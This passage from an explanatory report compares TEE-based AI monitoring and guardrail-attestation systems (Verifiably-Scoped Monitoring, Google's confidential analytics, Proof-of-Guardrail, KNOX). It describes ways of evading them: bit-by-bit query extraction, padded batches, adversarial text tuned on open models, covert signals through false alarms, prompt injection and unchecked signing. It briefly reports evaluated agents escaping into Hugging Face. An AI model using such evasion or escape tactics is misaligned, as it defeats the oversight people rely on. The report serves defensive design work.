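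An AI company could exploit this using only queries within the approved scope. Suppose it holds 1,048,576 encrypted conversations, exactly one of which would trigger the approved weapons query. The company submits half of them and asks whether any match. If the answer is yes, it splits that half in two and asks about one of the quarters. If the answer is no, it does the same with the other half. After 20 runs, each releasing one bit, it has identified the conversation. The search would take about five months at one run a week, or 20 seconds at one run a second.

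The plan therefore has to cap the number of runs as well as the output of each. The cap should apply to the logs as well as to the plan, because otherwise a company with three signed plans covering the same conversations would get three times the allowance.

Counts use up the allowance faster. A split of 40 conversations into two groups has 41 possible results (0 and 40, 1 and 39, and so on), which comes to about 5.4 bits before the minimum group size rules some of them out. A yes-or-no output can carry about 1.6 bits instead of 1 if the final policy check can withhold it, because the company then sees one of three outcomes (yes, no or nothing).

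The plan should also settle which conversations go into each run. In the Alice example the user uploads the batch, but in ordinary monitoring the AI company does. Because the company encrypts the logs with a public key that anyone can use, it could add invented conversations. Suppose it submits one real conversation with three invented ones about work and three about personal matters. A result of "4 work, 3 personal" would reveal that the real conversation was about work, and "3 work, 4 personal" would reveal that it was personal. Both groups have at least three members in either case, so the minimum group size does not protect the real conversation.

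A customer could prevent this by having its own software sign each conversation as it goes out. The TEE would then accept only complete weekly batches of signed conversations, so the company could not pad a batch or cut it in half. But the customer would need to install and maintain that software, which is much more work than signing a plan.

### Appeals against false alarms

A signed procedure will still make mistakes. The designers argue that whenever the model flags someone wrongly, some fact would show the mistake, and that the flagged party has a strong incentive to produce it. Their appeals procedure gives that party a limited time to do so.

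The flagged party can propose a small correction to the data. Suppose a scanner misread a client's name, Anthrix, as "anthrax" throughout a contract. The law firm submits the corrected spelling, the TEE runs the classifier again, and the flag disappears. The party can instead propose a second query whose answer would explain the flag. If a monitor that looks for threats against public figures flags "kill Lincoln by Friday", the firm could propose checking whether Lincoln is the name of a software project in those conversations.

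Both kinds of appeal run inside the TEE under signed prompts. The firm can therefore contest a flag without letting the company read the conversations or use the appeal to ask about something else.

A guilty party could also abuse the appeals procedure by submitting one small change after another until the flag disappeared. To discourage this, each plan has a public, append-only ledger that records when someone files an appeal and whether it succeeds. For a successful appeal, a language model in the TEE adds a short explanation, such as "Corrected a misspelled name." A row of failures would be a sign that someone was searching for a loophole, since an honest firm would need only an occasional correction that worked on the first attempt.

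The ledger is a weaker deterrent than it looks, again because the model is open. A guilty party can search for the loophole on its own copy, then file one appeal that succeeds immediately, so its ledger entry would look just like an honest firm's.

The designers expect the procedure to settle basically any dispute, because only a wrongly flagged party will have evidence that clears it. That seems too optimistic, because the decisive fact often lies outside the conversations. A lawyer who asks how a poison works may be preparing a murder defence, with a letter from the client as proof. The firm can upload the letter, but a model in a sealed machine can't telephone the client to check that it is genuine, and a poisoner could upload a forged one. Appeals should work well when the answer is in the data, as with misspellings and ambiguous names, but much less well when someone has to verify a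 claim about the outside world.

A weekly yes or no also makes appeals awkward, because the firm can't contest a flag without knowing which conversation caused it. The plan can address this by sending the company only the yes or no and telling the firm which conversation was flagged, much as OpenAI's system sends the full alert to the customer.

The designers also think that easy appeals allow a more sensitive classifier, since the parties can clear up the extra false alarms. If the law firm had 20,000 conversations a week and the classifier wrongly flagged one in a thousand, the firm would have about 20 false alarms to appeal each week. The weekly answer to "did anything match?" would then almost always be yes, whether or not anyone was making weapons, and the company would learn nothing from it until the appeals were over. A count of flags would be more useful to the company, though it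 would reveal a few more bits of information.

The ledger needs its own output limit because a model that has read private data writes its public explanations. Four words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 2,000 can carry about 44 bits, almost as much as a year of weekly yes-or-no answers. The plan could reduce this to 4 bits by having the model choose from a fixed list of 16 reasons.

### Text written to mislead the model

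People who know that a language model will read their conversations can add text meant to make it misclassify those conversations. Shumailov and colleagues warned that open models make this easier, because an attacker can prepare the text on a private copy. The design still needs an open model because both sides must be able to inspect it.

One of the designers' defences is to approve several interchangeable models and have the TEE choose one at random for each run. To be sure of success, an attacker then has to mislead all of them with the same text. With five models, text that works on only one gets through a fifth of the time. This helps less if the models make the same mistakes, and models trained on similar data may well share some.

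The designers also suggest that each side put its own secret filter in front of the model to detect such text. Attackers can't practice against a secret filter and may face a lawsuit if caught, so they have good reason not to try. A party flagged by mistake could appeal.

Secret filters fit poorly with a scheme meant to let both sides see what reads the data. Under the proposal, each filter would have read-only access and could output only a very small amount. That limits how much a dishonest filter can reveal, but its author can still choose what it reveals. The AI company could build one that reports "attack detected" whenever the law firm mentions a particular merger. The law firm would appeal and win, but the company would already know about the merger.

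Replacing the open model with a closed one would raise the same problem, because whoever trained it could have taught it to raise a false alarm as a coded message. The parties could reduce this risk by using five closed models from five unrelated suppliers and releasing a flag only when at least three agree. Sending a coded message would then require three suppliers to collude. This setup would also need five times the computing, and all five suppliers would have to be willing to load their models onto someone else's machine.

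### The state of the prototype

The designers have released their code, which runs example plans from start to finish in a real TEE. They host it on Tinfoil, a service that rents out machines with this hardware protection. A public repository lists the exact software image, and the measurement is compared with the published one on every connection, so an outsider can check which version is running. The designers acknowledge that this relies on the hardware being sound.

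They describe everything around that core as unfinished. The interface isn't ready for real users, and two people could not easily set up the system for their own purpose. Restarting the TEE may erase plans and data. Anyone can sign in to the public demonstration as both parties and see the data each has submitted.

This last shortcut is reasonable in a demonstration, but it shows how little an attestation covers by itself. One visitor can sign a plan as Alice, sign it again as OpenBrain and run it. The plan would have both required signatures, and the hardware would correctly report that the published software was running. A real deployment would also have to tie each signing key to a person or company, which attestation does not do.

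The designers say the system has also not faced a counterparty who wanted to break its guarantees.

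## Google's confidential analytics: data that only approved programs can decrypt

Google already runs a gate of this kind on real people's data. The company wants to know how people use the AI features on their phones, and the best evidence is what they say and type in private. *Federated analytics*, which Google introduced in 2020, shows engineers only combined results from many phones. In a newer form, *confidential federated analytics*, phones upload encrypted data that only approved programs inside TEEs can decrypt. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) announced the technique, which Google first used in its Gboard keyboard app.

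Google later deployed a system that is closer to AI monitoring, because a language model analyzes what people said. The system is used in Recorder, a transcription app for Google's Pixel phones, and Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*. They designed it assuming that the company running the analysis might try to learn about individuals. The company should see only totals with a formal guarantee of anonymity, and outsiders should be able to detect a breach without the company's help.

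### From a voice note to a chart

*Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* (Tandon) gives the example of a Pixel owner who dictates a reminder to call an insurance office about Michael Turner's claim, including a policy number, a phone number and a street address. Google's Recorder app uploads some transcripts from users who have switched on a setting called "Improve for everyone" (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025, *Toward provably private insights into AI use*).

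Before uploading a transcript, the phone encrypts it and attaches an *access policy*, which lists the programs that may decrypt it. Ordinary software on Google's servers moves the encrypted file but never holds a key, so nobody has to trust that software with the contents. A *key management service* in a TEE releases an upload's key only to a program whose attestation matches the upload's access policy.

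An approved program decrypts the transcript inside its own TEE. There, Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with about 4 billion parameters, sorts the transcript into a category such as "reminder" or "business meeting". The program resets the model after each upload, so one person's words can't affect the label on another person's recording. The system then counts the labels, adds random noise to the counts and drops categories that are too small, such as "alien encounter" in Tandon's example. Google's analysts receive only the remaining noisy counts. Tandon says the largest batches contain roughly 100,000 inputs, all processed on CPUs, and that speed and memory are the obstacles to using larger models.

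### What the phone checks before it uploads

An access policy has three layers:

- The top layer lists the pipelines, meaning the separate kinds of analysis that may use the data.
- The middle layer lists the approved versions of each pipeline, so that Google doesn't have to replace the policy at the same moment as the software.
- The bottom layer describes one version exactly. It identifies the programs by their hashes, says what data each program receives and produces, and fixes the privacy settings under which it must run.

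In Cheu and colleagues' sample policy, many copies of a program each count a slice of the uploads. They pass encrypted partial totals to a final program, which merges them and adds noise. Because the bottom layer fixes these connections, Google can't send the partial totals to an analyst before the noise is added.

Usually only one version of a pipeline processes a given upload, but the key service will release keys to any version on the list. An outside reviewer therefore has to read every listed version.

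The phone accepts a policy only with proof that the policy's hash is in a public transparency log. It requires the same proof for the key service's software and checks that the encryption key came from that software. The key service examines the analysis programs later, when the phone may be switched off, so the phone doesn't have to.

Google writes the library that attaches the policies, and Cheu and colleagues don't describe any outside party that must sign a policy. Journalists or rival companies can read a policy in the log and complain about it, and a Recorder user who dislikes it can turn the setting off. This gives users less power than the law firm had with its co-signature.

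### How noise protects one recording

*Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much one record can change a published result. Let D and D′ be two collections of uploads that are identical except that one of them contains one extra upload. A procedure M that involves some randomness is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

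One upload can make any result more or less likely by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε (epsilon) is 1. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails.

Suppose someone at Google knows that 40 uploaded recordings are about hospital visits, but not whether Alice uploaded a 41st. The program adds noise from a *Laplace distribution* to the count before publishing it. With ε = 1, each further step of 1 away from the true count is about 2.7 times less likely. The program publishes 42, which is one step from 41 and two from 40, so this result is about 2.7 times as likely if Alice's recording is in the data. If the person at Google had thought there was a 50% chance that it was, they would now put the chance at about 73% (2.718 ÷ 3.718), the highest estimate any published count could justify. The count for a category with 5,000 recordings would also typically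 be off by about one, so the chart remains useful.

Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024) describes guarantees with ε = 1 as strong and ε = 10 as reasonable, provided δ is small. "Reasonable" is generous, because ε = 10 allows the odds to change by a factor of about 22,000, which could take the person at Google from even odds to near certainty. This worst case assumes the attacker knows everything except Alice's record. Real attackers rarely know that much, but a company that controls the servers can get closer to it than most.

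The allowance δ matters when the program doesn't know the categories in advance. If "alien encounter" appears in the chart, somebody must have recorded one. The program can guard against revealing this by publishing only categories whose noisy count exceeds a threshold. With the noise in the example and a threshold of 24, a category recorded only once would be published less than one time in ten billion. Gboard's language models use a δ of that size, 10⁻¹⁰.

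The noise also defeats an attack that worked against the minimum group size in Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring, in which a company surrounds one real conversation with invented ones. The company can still subtract the invented conversations, but is left with one real conversation plus noise. Cheu and colleagues planned to add an optional minimum group size, and they warn that it suits only customers who trust whoever runs the pipeline, since that party can fill a group with fakes.

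Attackers can also use fake uploads to exploit the program's settings. A long recording may cover a dozen topics, so the program limits how many topics one upload can count towards and scales the noise to that limit. Analysts can't look at the data to choose the limit, so the program estimates it from a sample, aiming for one that about 83% of uploads stay within.

Cheu and colleagues show how an exact estimate of the limit would expose someone. Suppose Alice's recording is about "normal" alone or about "normal" and "embarrassing". An attacker mixes it with 82 invented uploads on one topic and 17 on two. When the program sorts all 100 by number of topics, Alice's is the 83rd, so the limit is 1 or 2 depending on what she recorded. The system therefore adds noise to this estimate as well. It also uses separate uploads for choosing the limit and for counting.

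### Counting how often an upload has been used

If Google could count the hospital recordings 100 times with fresh noise, the average would usually be within about 0.14 of the true number, close enough to tell 40 from 41 easily. Privacy losses add up the same way yes-or-no answers do. Two results with ε = 1 from the same upload give a weaker combined guarantee of ε = 2.

The access policy therefore limits how many results an upload may contribute to, and the sample policy sets the limit at one. The key service enforces this limit by recording what each pipeline has already used. The record can be as short as a statement that all data from before a certain date are used up. The last program outputs the final result in encrypted form, and the key service releases the decryption key only if it receives an update to the record.

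The key service keeps the record and the decryption keys in the same database, which exists only in the memory of several TEEs. An operator who restarted all of them to wipe the record and start again would also destroy the keys, making the uploads permanently unreadable.

Deliberately crashing a program is a subtler way to get a second result from it. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a newer Google system, which trains models on phone data, guards against this. For example, suppose a program trains for 1,000 rounds and publishes a noisy version of the model every ten rounds. If it fails during round 206, it may resume only from a state saved in rounds 200 to 205. Going back further would make it publish the model from round 200 again with different noise, and anyone who held both versions could learn more than the privacy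 guarantee allows.

### One upload or one person?

Cheu and colleagues say that the guarantee covers a single upload, but Lagzdin and Ramage describe it as a guarantee for each user, with ε = 1 for the Recorder chart. The difference matters for anyone who records often. If five of Alice's recordings went into one chart and each upload had ε = 1, Alice's overall guarantee would be only ε = 5, which allows a factor of about 148.

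Both descriptions can be true if each phone contributes at most one upload to a chart. Cheu and colleagues note that a team wanting protection for each user and week must carefully schedule phone uploads. Neither the paper nor the blog post gives Recorder's schedule. If the user-level guarantee depends on that schedule, checking only the server programs doesn't verify the whole guarantee. Google planned to close this gap by putting a consistent ID inside each encrypted upload, so the server programs could group one person's uploads before counting.

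Even with a weekly guarantee for each user, privacy loss can add up over time. If a user contributes to 52 weekly charts at ε = 1, the guarantee for the year is ε = 52 in the worst case, which is practically no guarantee. The limit on reusing an upload doesn't prevent this, because each week's recording is new.

### The prompt is not in the policy

Cheu and colleagues leave the processing before the count, including the prompt, out of the access policy. They explain that the privacy guarantee doesn't require it to be included. The program must handle each upload separately and add noise afterwards, but the privacy calculation is the same whatever the prompt says.

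| Part of the analysis | Does the access policy fix it? |
|---|---|
| The programs that may decrypt the upload | Yes |
| The counting method, ε and δ | Yes |
| The number of results an upload may contribute to | Yes |
| The model's weights | No, the operator loads them at run time |
| The prompt | No, the operator loads it at run time |

The system limits what Google can learn about one person, but Google can still change the question it asks about everyone. Suppose Google changed the prompt from "What kind of recording is this?" to "Does the speaker support a strike?" The phones would attach the same policy, the transparency log would need no new entry, and the key service would release the same keys. Google would learn roughly how many recordings have a speaker who supports a strike, but very little about whether Alice's recording is one of them.

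Google's researchers openly present the freedom to change prompts as an advantage. Tandon's slides summarize the design as "Any prompt in DP Histogram out", where DP stands for differential privacy and a histogram is a chart of counts. Lagzdin and Ramage say that developers can change the prompt frequently, and that even a prompt designed to single out one user would fail to do so. They also write that "No other analyses can be performed on the data". This is true in the sense that no other programs can process the data, but developers can still use the approved programs to ask new questions. Google could publish every prompt it uses, but a user's phone couldn't confirm that the list was complete.

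There are good reasons for this design. Most people who worry about such a system fear exposure, and a noisy count exposes nobody. A team that finds a badly worded prompt can fix it the same day without needing anyone to sign the change. Reviewers can check a counting program once, whereas they would have to judge the wording of each new prompt.

The argument against it is that facts about groups can also hurt people. If uploads recorded the speaker's employer, Google could count the strike supporters at a firm of 200 people, and with ε = 1 the count would typically be off by about one. An employer who learned that about 37 of its staff supported a strike could close the office without knowing any of their names. Consent is also a problem, because someone who agreed to help improve a transcription app might refuse to take part in a political poll, even an anonymous one.

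Signing the exact question prevents this kind of switch, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer is anonymous. The law firm and its AI company could sign a prompt to identify which employee asked about nerve agents, and they may want to do so for safety monitoring.

Google's method can't reliably detect a lone weapon-maker, because differential privacy hides that person as well as it hides everyone else. If a weekly yes-or-no answer depended on a single conversation and had to satisfy ε = 1 with a negligible δ, no method could be right more than about 73% of the time both when the conversation was there and when it wasn't. The method suits questions about how often something happens, such as how many users are frustrated or how often a summary is wrong.

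The two kinds of approval could work together. The system Daly and colleagues describe puts an entire Python program into the access policy, so everyone can read it in the transparency log. Google could write the prompt into that program, and the phone would then upload data only if the prompt was public. But each upload stays tied to the policy it arrived with, so a new prompt would need new uploads.

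Daly and colleagues chose not to require this. While the program runs, their system lets the operator load parameters, and even rules for processing each user's data, that never become public. Auditors can read how the program uses them and confirm that the privacy guarantee holds, but they can't tell what the rules detect.

The restrictions don't seem to have hurt the quality of Google's models much. In a test with 3.5 million devices in each group, a Gboard model trained in the new system used about a third of the privacy budget of the model then in production. People typed about as fast with the new model as with the old one, and corrected its suggestions about as often.

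### What the guarantee leaves out

Lagzdin and Ramage qualify their claims as "subject to known weaknesses in current-generation TEEs". These weaknesses include side channels, such as the length of an encrypted file or a program's running time. Cheu and colleagues say their system does not yet protect against side channels.

Nobody outside Google can verify when its data become unreadable. The key service erases each key when it expires, but it has no trusted clock and relies on the time that Google's machines report. Cheu and colleagues argue that Google has a reason to report the time honestly. If the clock is too far behind, new keys look expired and phones refuse to upload, and if it is too far ahead, the service destroys the keys to older data early. This argument holds while Google wants new uploads. A company that had stopped collecting data and only wanted to keep what it had could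 let the clock run slow and lose little, though it would still need an approved program to read the data.

The system also assumes that the company running the analysis and the maker of the TEE hardware are independent and don't collude. This is plausible for the Recorder deployment, which runs on AMD processors. But Google wants to run larger models on its own AI chips, called TPUs. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that Google's first TPU system with confidential computing built into the hardware uses AMD processors as hosts. The hosts check each TPU's identity and security settings before giving it access to protected memory. AMD's hardware would still protect the host, but the model would process people's transcripts on a chip that Google designed. TechRadar adds that important security details remain unpublished.

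### Measuring safety classifiers on phones

In May 2026, Google described extending its confidential analytics to AI safety tools. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) explains how the system could measure the performance of SafetyCore, an Android service that helps apps protect users from unwanted content. SafetyCore's classifiers run on the phone, and the content they examine stays there. Google's engineers want to know which threats the classifiers catch and where they need improvement.

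Google added a layer of cryptography for this purpose because researchers keep finding new side channels in TEEs. Each phone encrypts its numbers and sends them in a single message. The server can add up the encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Small committees of phones then help it decrypt the total, which includes noise. The program that adds the numbers still runs in a TEE, so outsiders can check which code is running, but someone who broke into the TEE would find only ciphertext and the noisy total. Gascón and Raykova write that Google is using the method to improve SafetyCore's classifiers, but also that SafetyCore "will leverage" it, so it may not yet have been fully deployed when they wrote.

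This version can only add, so no language model on the server can process a transcript. The phone has to compute its answer before it encrypts anything. Google therefore can't run a new analysis on data it has already collected, although it can with Recorder transcripts. It would have to send new instructions to the phones, where a determined researcher might find them.

Gascón and Raykova say that engineers will be able to measure the classifiers' "true positive" rate, meaning the share of real threats they catch. This requires knowing which content was really a threat. The post describes the data SafetyCore will evaluate only as "metadata indicative of the effectiveness of its tools". If the metadata record, for example, whether a user dismissed a warning, they will be a rough guide, since people dismiss correct warnings too. Such metadata would also miss every threat that never triggered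 a warning.

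## Proof-of-Guardrail and KNOX: showing that a safety check ran on an AI agent

A *guardrail* is a program that checks what an AI agent reads, writes or is about to do, and can block it. For example, a guardrail might block a request for a poison recipe or stop an agent from paying an account the user never mentioned. Some guardrails apply fixed rules, and others are language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe.

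In the earlier cases, people feared that a monitor would look at too much. Someone who relies on another company's agent worries instead that the developer advertises a safety check but never runs it. The agent runs on the developer's machines, and an unchecked answer looks just like a checked one. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 prominent agents and found no documented guardrails for nine and no internal safety results for 25. HubSpot, which sells tools for building business agents, names its protection software and the firm that tested its security, but doesn't publish the test methods or results.

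### A signed receipt for each answer

Sahara AI's *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents, and What (Not) to Trust from It* illustrates the problem with a fictional product called ALICE Finance Copilot. Its developer advertises fact-checked, neutral answers, but has switched off the fact-checker and told the agent to promote ALICE's own shares. When a user asks about the shares, the agent answers that they will rise tenfold within a year.

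The developer of an honest agent may want to keep its instructions secret, and so may not want to prove good faith by publishing everything. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by splitting the software in two. A public *wrapper* program, which contains the guardrail and its settings, loads into a TEE first, and the hardware measures it. The developer's private agent goes in afterwards as secret input, so it doesn't change the measurement.

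Inside the TEE, the wrapper runs a small server that relays everything between the agent and its language model. The agent has no other route to a model, so the server can apply the guardrail to each message, tool call and answer.

The wrapper then asks the hardware for an attestation that includes the measurement and Hash(x, r), where x is the user's message and r is the response. Anyone can compute that hash, so it is evidence that the guardrail ran only because the wrapper's code is public and reviewers can confirm that a response has to pass through the guardrail before the wrapper gets it signed.

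A user can check the result without contacting the developer:

1. Ask the agent for the attestation document.
2. Check that its signature traces back to the TEE's supplier, which was Amazon in the experiments.
3. Compare the measurement with one computed from the published wrapper.
4. Hash the response and compare the result with the signed hash.

Jin and colleagues also put an agent on the messaging service Telegram, using a looser version in which the signature covers the answer but not the question. A developer could therefore present a genuine signed answer, such as "Yes, that sounds sensible", under a different question. The document's timestamp would reveal the reuse of an old answer, but not of one from a minute earlier.

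Their sample chat shows another problem, which is that the signed text can differ from the reply on the screen. A user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new crypto token. The reply on the screen begins "No. You should not put the entire $20,000", while the signed text begins "No. Do not put the whole". The model probably writes its answer once for signing and again for the chat. Both versions give the same advice here. But under Sahara AI's instructions, users hash the copy that comes with the document, and that copy will match its own hash whatever the screen shows. Users also have to compare it with the reply they received.

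### Delay, cost and tampering

For their experiments, Jin and colleagues used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run tools and talk to people on its owner's behalf. Its language model was OpenAI's GPT-5.1. They tried two guardrails. Llama Guard 3, a classifier with 8 billion parameters, labels messages as safe or unsafe. Loki picks out the factual claims in an answer and looks them up on the web.

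Running in the TEE made each step 25% to 38% slower, and signing added about a tenth of a second. The average times add up to about 3.5 seconds for an answer with a Llama Guard check, up from 2.5, and about 23 seconds for one with a Loki check, up from 18. Someone chatting with a bot would hardly notice the extra second with Llama Guard. With Loki, most of the wait comes from the fact-check, which takes 16 seconds even on an ordinary server.

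The server cost 19.2 cents an hour with the TEE, 18.5 times the roughly one cent it cost without. Over a 30-day month, that is about $138 instead of $7.50. The increase is mainly because the TEE has to hold the whole system in memory, which requires a bigger machine. The difference would be negligible for a bank but might matter to a hobbyist running a free bot.

To test whether users could detect tampering, the researchers changed a line of the guardrail's code (10 trials), a random byte of the attestation (100 trials), or the response shown to the user (100 trials). Verification failed every time, as it should. These tests confirm that the hashes and signatures work, but they don't cover the harder attack, in which the published wrapper runs unchanged and the private agent bypasses it.

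### Why the proof is not a safety certificate

Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety, partly because guardrails make mistakes. On the paper's test data, Llama Guard caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of its "unsafe" labels were wrong. Loki caught 81% of the false statements but rejected 39% of the true ones.

A dishonest developer can also deliberately exploit the guardrail's weaknesses. As with the open model in Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring, the developer of ALICE Finance Copilot could test the agent against a private copy of the public guardrail and rewrite the agent's instructions until its false investment advice got through. Each misleading answer would then come with a valid proof, and users might trust it more than an answer with no proof.

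The wrapper may have security holes too. In *ClawGuard*, Jin calls the released software a research prototype and says its assurance assumes that nobody can run arbitrary commands inside the TEE. This is a strong assumption for OpenClaw, which is useful largely because it can run commands. An agent that could run them inside the TEE might ask the signing service to sign text that the guardrail had not checked. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load only written instructions into the TEE, not their own code.

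In the experiments, Llama Guard ran outside the TEE. The wrapper sent each text to OpenRouter, the reseller whose hosting companies featured in the bait tests. The measured code determines where the wrapper sends the text and can check the identity of the server that answers, but the attestation doesn't show which model the hosting company ran. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for unusual wording across many responses to detect hosts that secretly substitute a cheaper model. It notes that partial substitution is invisible in any single response. In 13 of 16 settings, its test had at least a 69% chance of detecting a host that substituted another model in a tenth of its answers. A safety classifier that returns little more than "safe" or "unsafe" would give such a test much less wording to examine.

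Running Llama Guard inside the TEE would solve this, but the model would run slowly because Jin and colleagues used the same kind of Amazon enclave as the Attestable Audits prototype.

The researchers recommend that users accept proofs only for guardrails and wrappers that count as best practice. They expect shared benchmarks, published research and *red-teaming* (deliberate attempts to break a system) to show which ones qualify, since few users will read the code. That seems right, but a casual user must then trust whoever keeps the list of good guardrails, and no such list exists yet.

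### KNOX: a policy made for one request

Llama Guard applies the same standards to every user. But for an agent that sends emails and opens files, the right action depends on the request. Emailing a medical report to Dr Lund is fine if the user asked for that, but it is a serious breach if the user asked only for a summary.

In *KNOX*, Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) describe a system that writes a new policy for every request. They built it with the EU's AI Act in mind. The Act requires member states to set up *regulatory sandboxes*, where companies can test AI systems under supervision before selling them. Regulators need evidence of what a system did in the sandbox, but companies don't want to hand over their models. KNOX therefore runs the whole agent in TEEs, including one on the GPU, and produces a signed record that regulators in several countries can check separately.

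KNOX mainly addresses *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email so that the agent follows them. It does this by separating planning from acting. A *planner* model reads only the user's request and lists the necessary tool calls in order. An *executor* model then carries out the plan and reads any outside material.

Suppose a paralegal at the law firm asks an agent: "Summarize the medical report in the Okafor file and email the summary to our expert, Dr Lund." From the plan, KNOX builds a *policy manifest* with four kinds of limit:

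- The executor may open that report and then send one email to Dr Lund, in that order.
- Any disclosure must comply with the privacy laws listed, such as the EU's GDPR or the American health-privacy law HIPAA.
- The software may make only the *system calls* these tools need. A system call is a request to the operating system, for example to open a file or connect to a network.
- The run must end after a set number of steps or when someone stops it.

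Before the executor starts, the TEE signs a hash of everything that went into the manifest and everything that came out:

Sign(H(p, C, R, T, Γ)).

Here p is the paralegal's request, C is the list of what each tool needs, R is the set of applicable laws, T is the planned sequence and Γ is the set of limits. If someone later changes the manifest to also allow an email to a marketing company, the hash changes and the signature no longer matches.

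A developer could try to loosen the policy earlier by adding "and copy in our sales team" to the request before the planner reads it. KNOX would sign the resulting manifest because it follows from the altered request. The paralegal could spot the added words in the record, but a regulator who never saw the original request could not. The signature also doesn't show that the planner interpreted the request correctly. The experiments used Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, as the planner. If it wrote down the wrong Lund's address, KNOX would enforce that address.

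### What KNOX checks and signs

A program called the *reference monitor* checks each action against the manifest before it happens. For the planned sequence, it compares hashes, so the tool, its settings and its place in the order must all match. The monitor blocks an email to an unlisted address even if text on a malicious web page persuades the agent to send it.

An exact match can't cover details that are unavailable at planning time. The sample manifest that Duddu and colleagues print fixes the recipient of an email but not its text, which doesn't exist until the executor has read the file. A hidden instruction to leave the worst diagnosis out of the summary would apparently pass this check. Exact matching also works badly for requests such as "book whichever flight is cheapest", because the right booking depends on what the agent finds. Duddu and colleagues accept that KNOX may block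 harmless actions, because regulators can use the share of blocked actions to decide whether an agent is ready for release.

Deciding whether a disclosure is lawful under privacy law takes judgement, so the monitor passes that question to another language model. Each disclosure is described by its sender, recipient, subject, type of information, and purpose or terms. For example, it may be lawful to send lab results to an insurer for payment but not to a marketing company.

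KNOX signs evidence at each stage:

| Stage | What the signature ties together | Deception it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Making the policy | The request, the laws, the plan and the limits | Swapping in a looser policy later |
| Each model call | The model's weights, its input and its output | Substituting another model |
| Each check | The proposed action, the expected action and the verdict | Passing off an unchecked action as checked |
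| Each legal judgement | The disclosure, the law, the judging model and its answer | Changing the judge or its answer |
| A stop | The cause and the point in the run | Passing off a doctored record as an interrupted run |
| Sharing out work | Each sub-agent and its part of the plan | Hiding or adding a sub-agent |
| The finished record | Every entry, in order | Deleting, moving or editing an entry |

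The last signature relies on a *hash chain*. Each entry i in the record has its own hash, mᵢ, and a running value combines it with everything before it:

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ mᵢ),

where ‖ means joining the pieces end to end. If somebody deletes the third entry of ten, the third running value changes, and so does every later one. The hardware needs to sign only the final value, together with a hash of how the entries branch when several agents work at once. A regulator can recompute both from the record.

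Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that the attestation alone can't confirm that KNOX's limits on system calls were in place. The hardware measures the operating system when it starts, but KNOX sets those limits later, for each request.

### How well KNOX worked

Duddu and colleagues tested KNOX on scenarios from InjecAgent, a collection of prompt-injection attacks. They converted its 333 tools, which imitate services such as Gmail and Slack, into functions that return placeholder answers. They used three open models in turn as the executor.

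The monitor blocked every tool call that departed from the plan and allowed every permitted call. This result was almost certain because the monitor uses an equality check, so it mostly confirms that the software works as designed. It doesn't measure how often the planner writes a good plan for a messy real request.

The legal judge made mistakes. With Llama-3.1-8B or Ministral-3-14B as the executor, the monitor blocked all the unlawful disclosures but also some lawful ones (4% with Llama and 10% with Ministral). With Gemma-3-12B, it blocked only 81.8% of the unlawful disclosures, which doesn't fit the researchers' summary that the monitor prevents any deviation.

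In a separate test of 100 unauthorized system calls, KNOX's reference monitor alone prevented 74%, because it can't track what a tool does once the tool is running. Adding the second layer of defence, limits in the operating system, raised this to 100%.

Duddu and colleagues suggest that such limits could contain escapes like the one in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. KNOX can block all network access for a task that doesn't need it. But the paralegal's agent has to send an email, so its manifest must permit network connections, and KNOX's system-call filter can't distinguish a connection to the mail server from one to another destination.

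The four checks together added less than 0.5% to the running time. This figure covers record-keeping, hashing and signing, but not the judging model's running time, which is part of the baseline. It also excludes the overhead of running models in a TEE.

### The paralegal's request under each system

Suppose the developer of the law firm's agent makes several false claims about the Okafor job. In the table, Proof-of-Guardrail uses the Loki fact-checker, as in the experiments.

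| False claim | Proof-of-Guardrail | KNOX |
|---|---|---|
| "The published check ran," when the developer had disabled it | Exposed, because the measurement doesn't match | Exposed, because the record has no valid attestation |
| "We held the agent to your request," after loosening the policy | Passes, because no policy is tied to the request | Exposed, if the verifier knows the original request |
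| "The agent never tried to email anyone else," when it did | Passes, because Loki checks facts and not recipients | Exposed, because the record contains the blocked attempt |
| "The model we named wrote the summary," when the host used a cheaper one | Passes, because the model runs outside the TEE | Exposed, because the weights have a different hash |
| "The summary is accurate," when it isn't | Passes if Loki misses the error | Passes, because no check covers accuracy |
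| "The client consented," when the client had not | Passes | Passes if the agent's information wrongly shows consent |

KNOX exposes more of these claims because it records actions, and it can identify the models because it runs open ones inside the TEE. A developer that depends on GPT-5.1 can't do that without OpenAI's help. Proof-of-Guardrail requires much less of a developer and suits a chatbot whose main risk is a bad answer. Neither system would reveal a second agent that read the Okafor file on another machine.

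### Checking facts the agent can't supply

Consent is hard for both systems to check because the evidence for it lies outside the agent. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes a different kind of check, modelled on how a pharmacy requires a valid prescription without asking how the doctor reached the diagnosis. The agent may plan as it likes but cannot carry out certain high-risk actions itself. For those actions, it must bring signed facts from independent sources to a *hub*, which applies a fixed rule.

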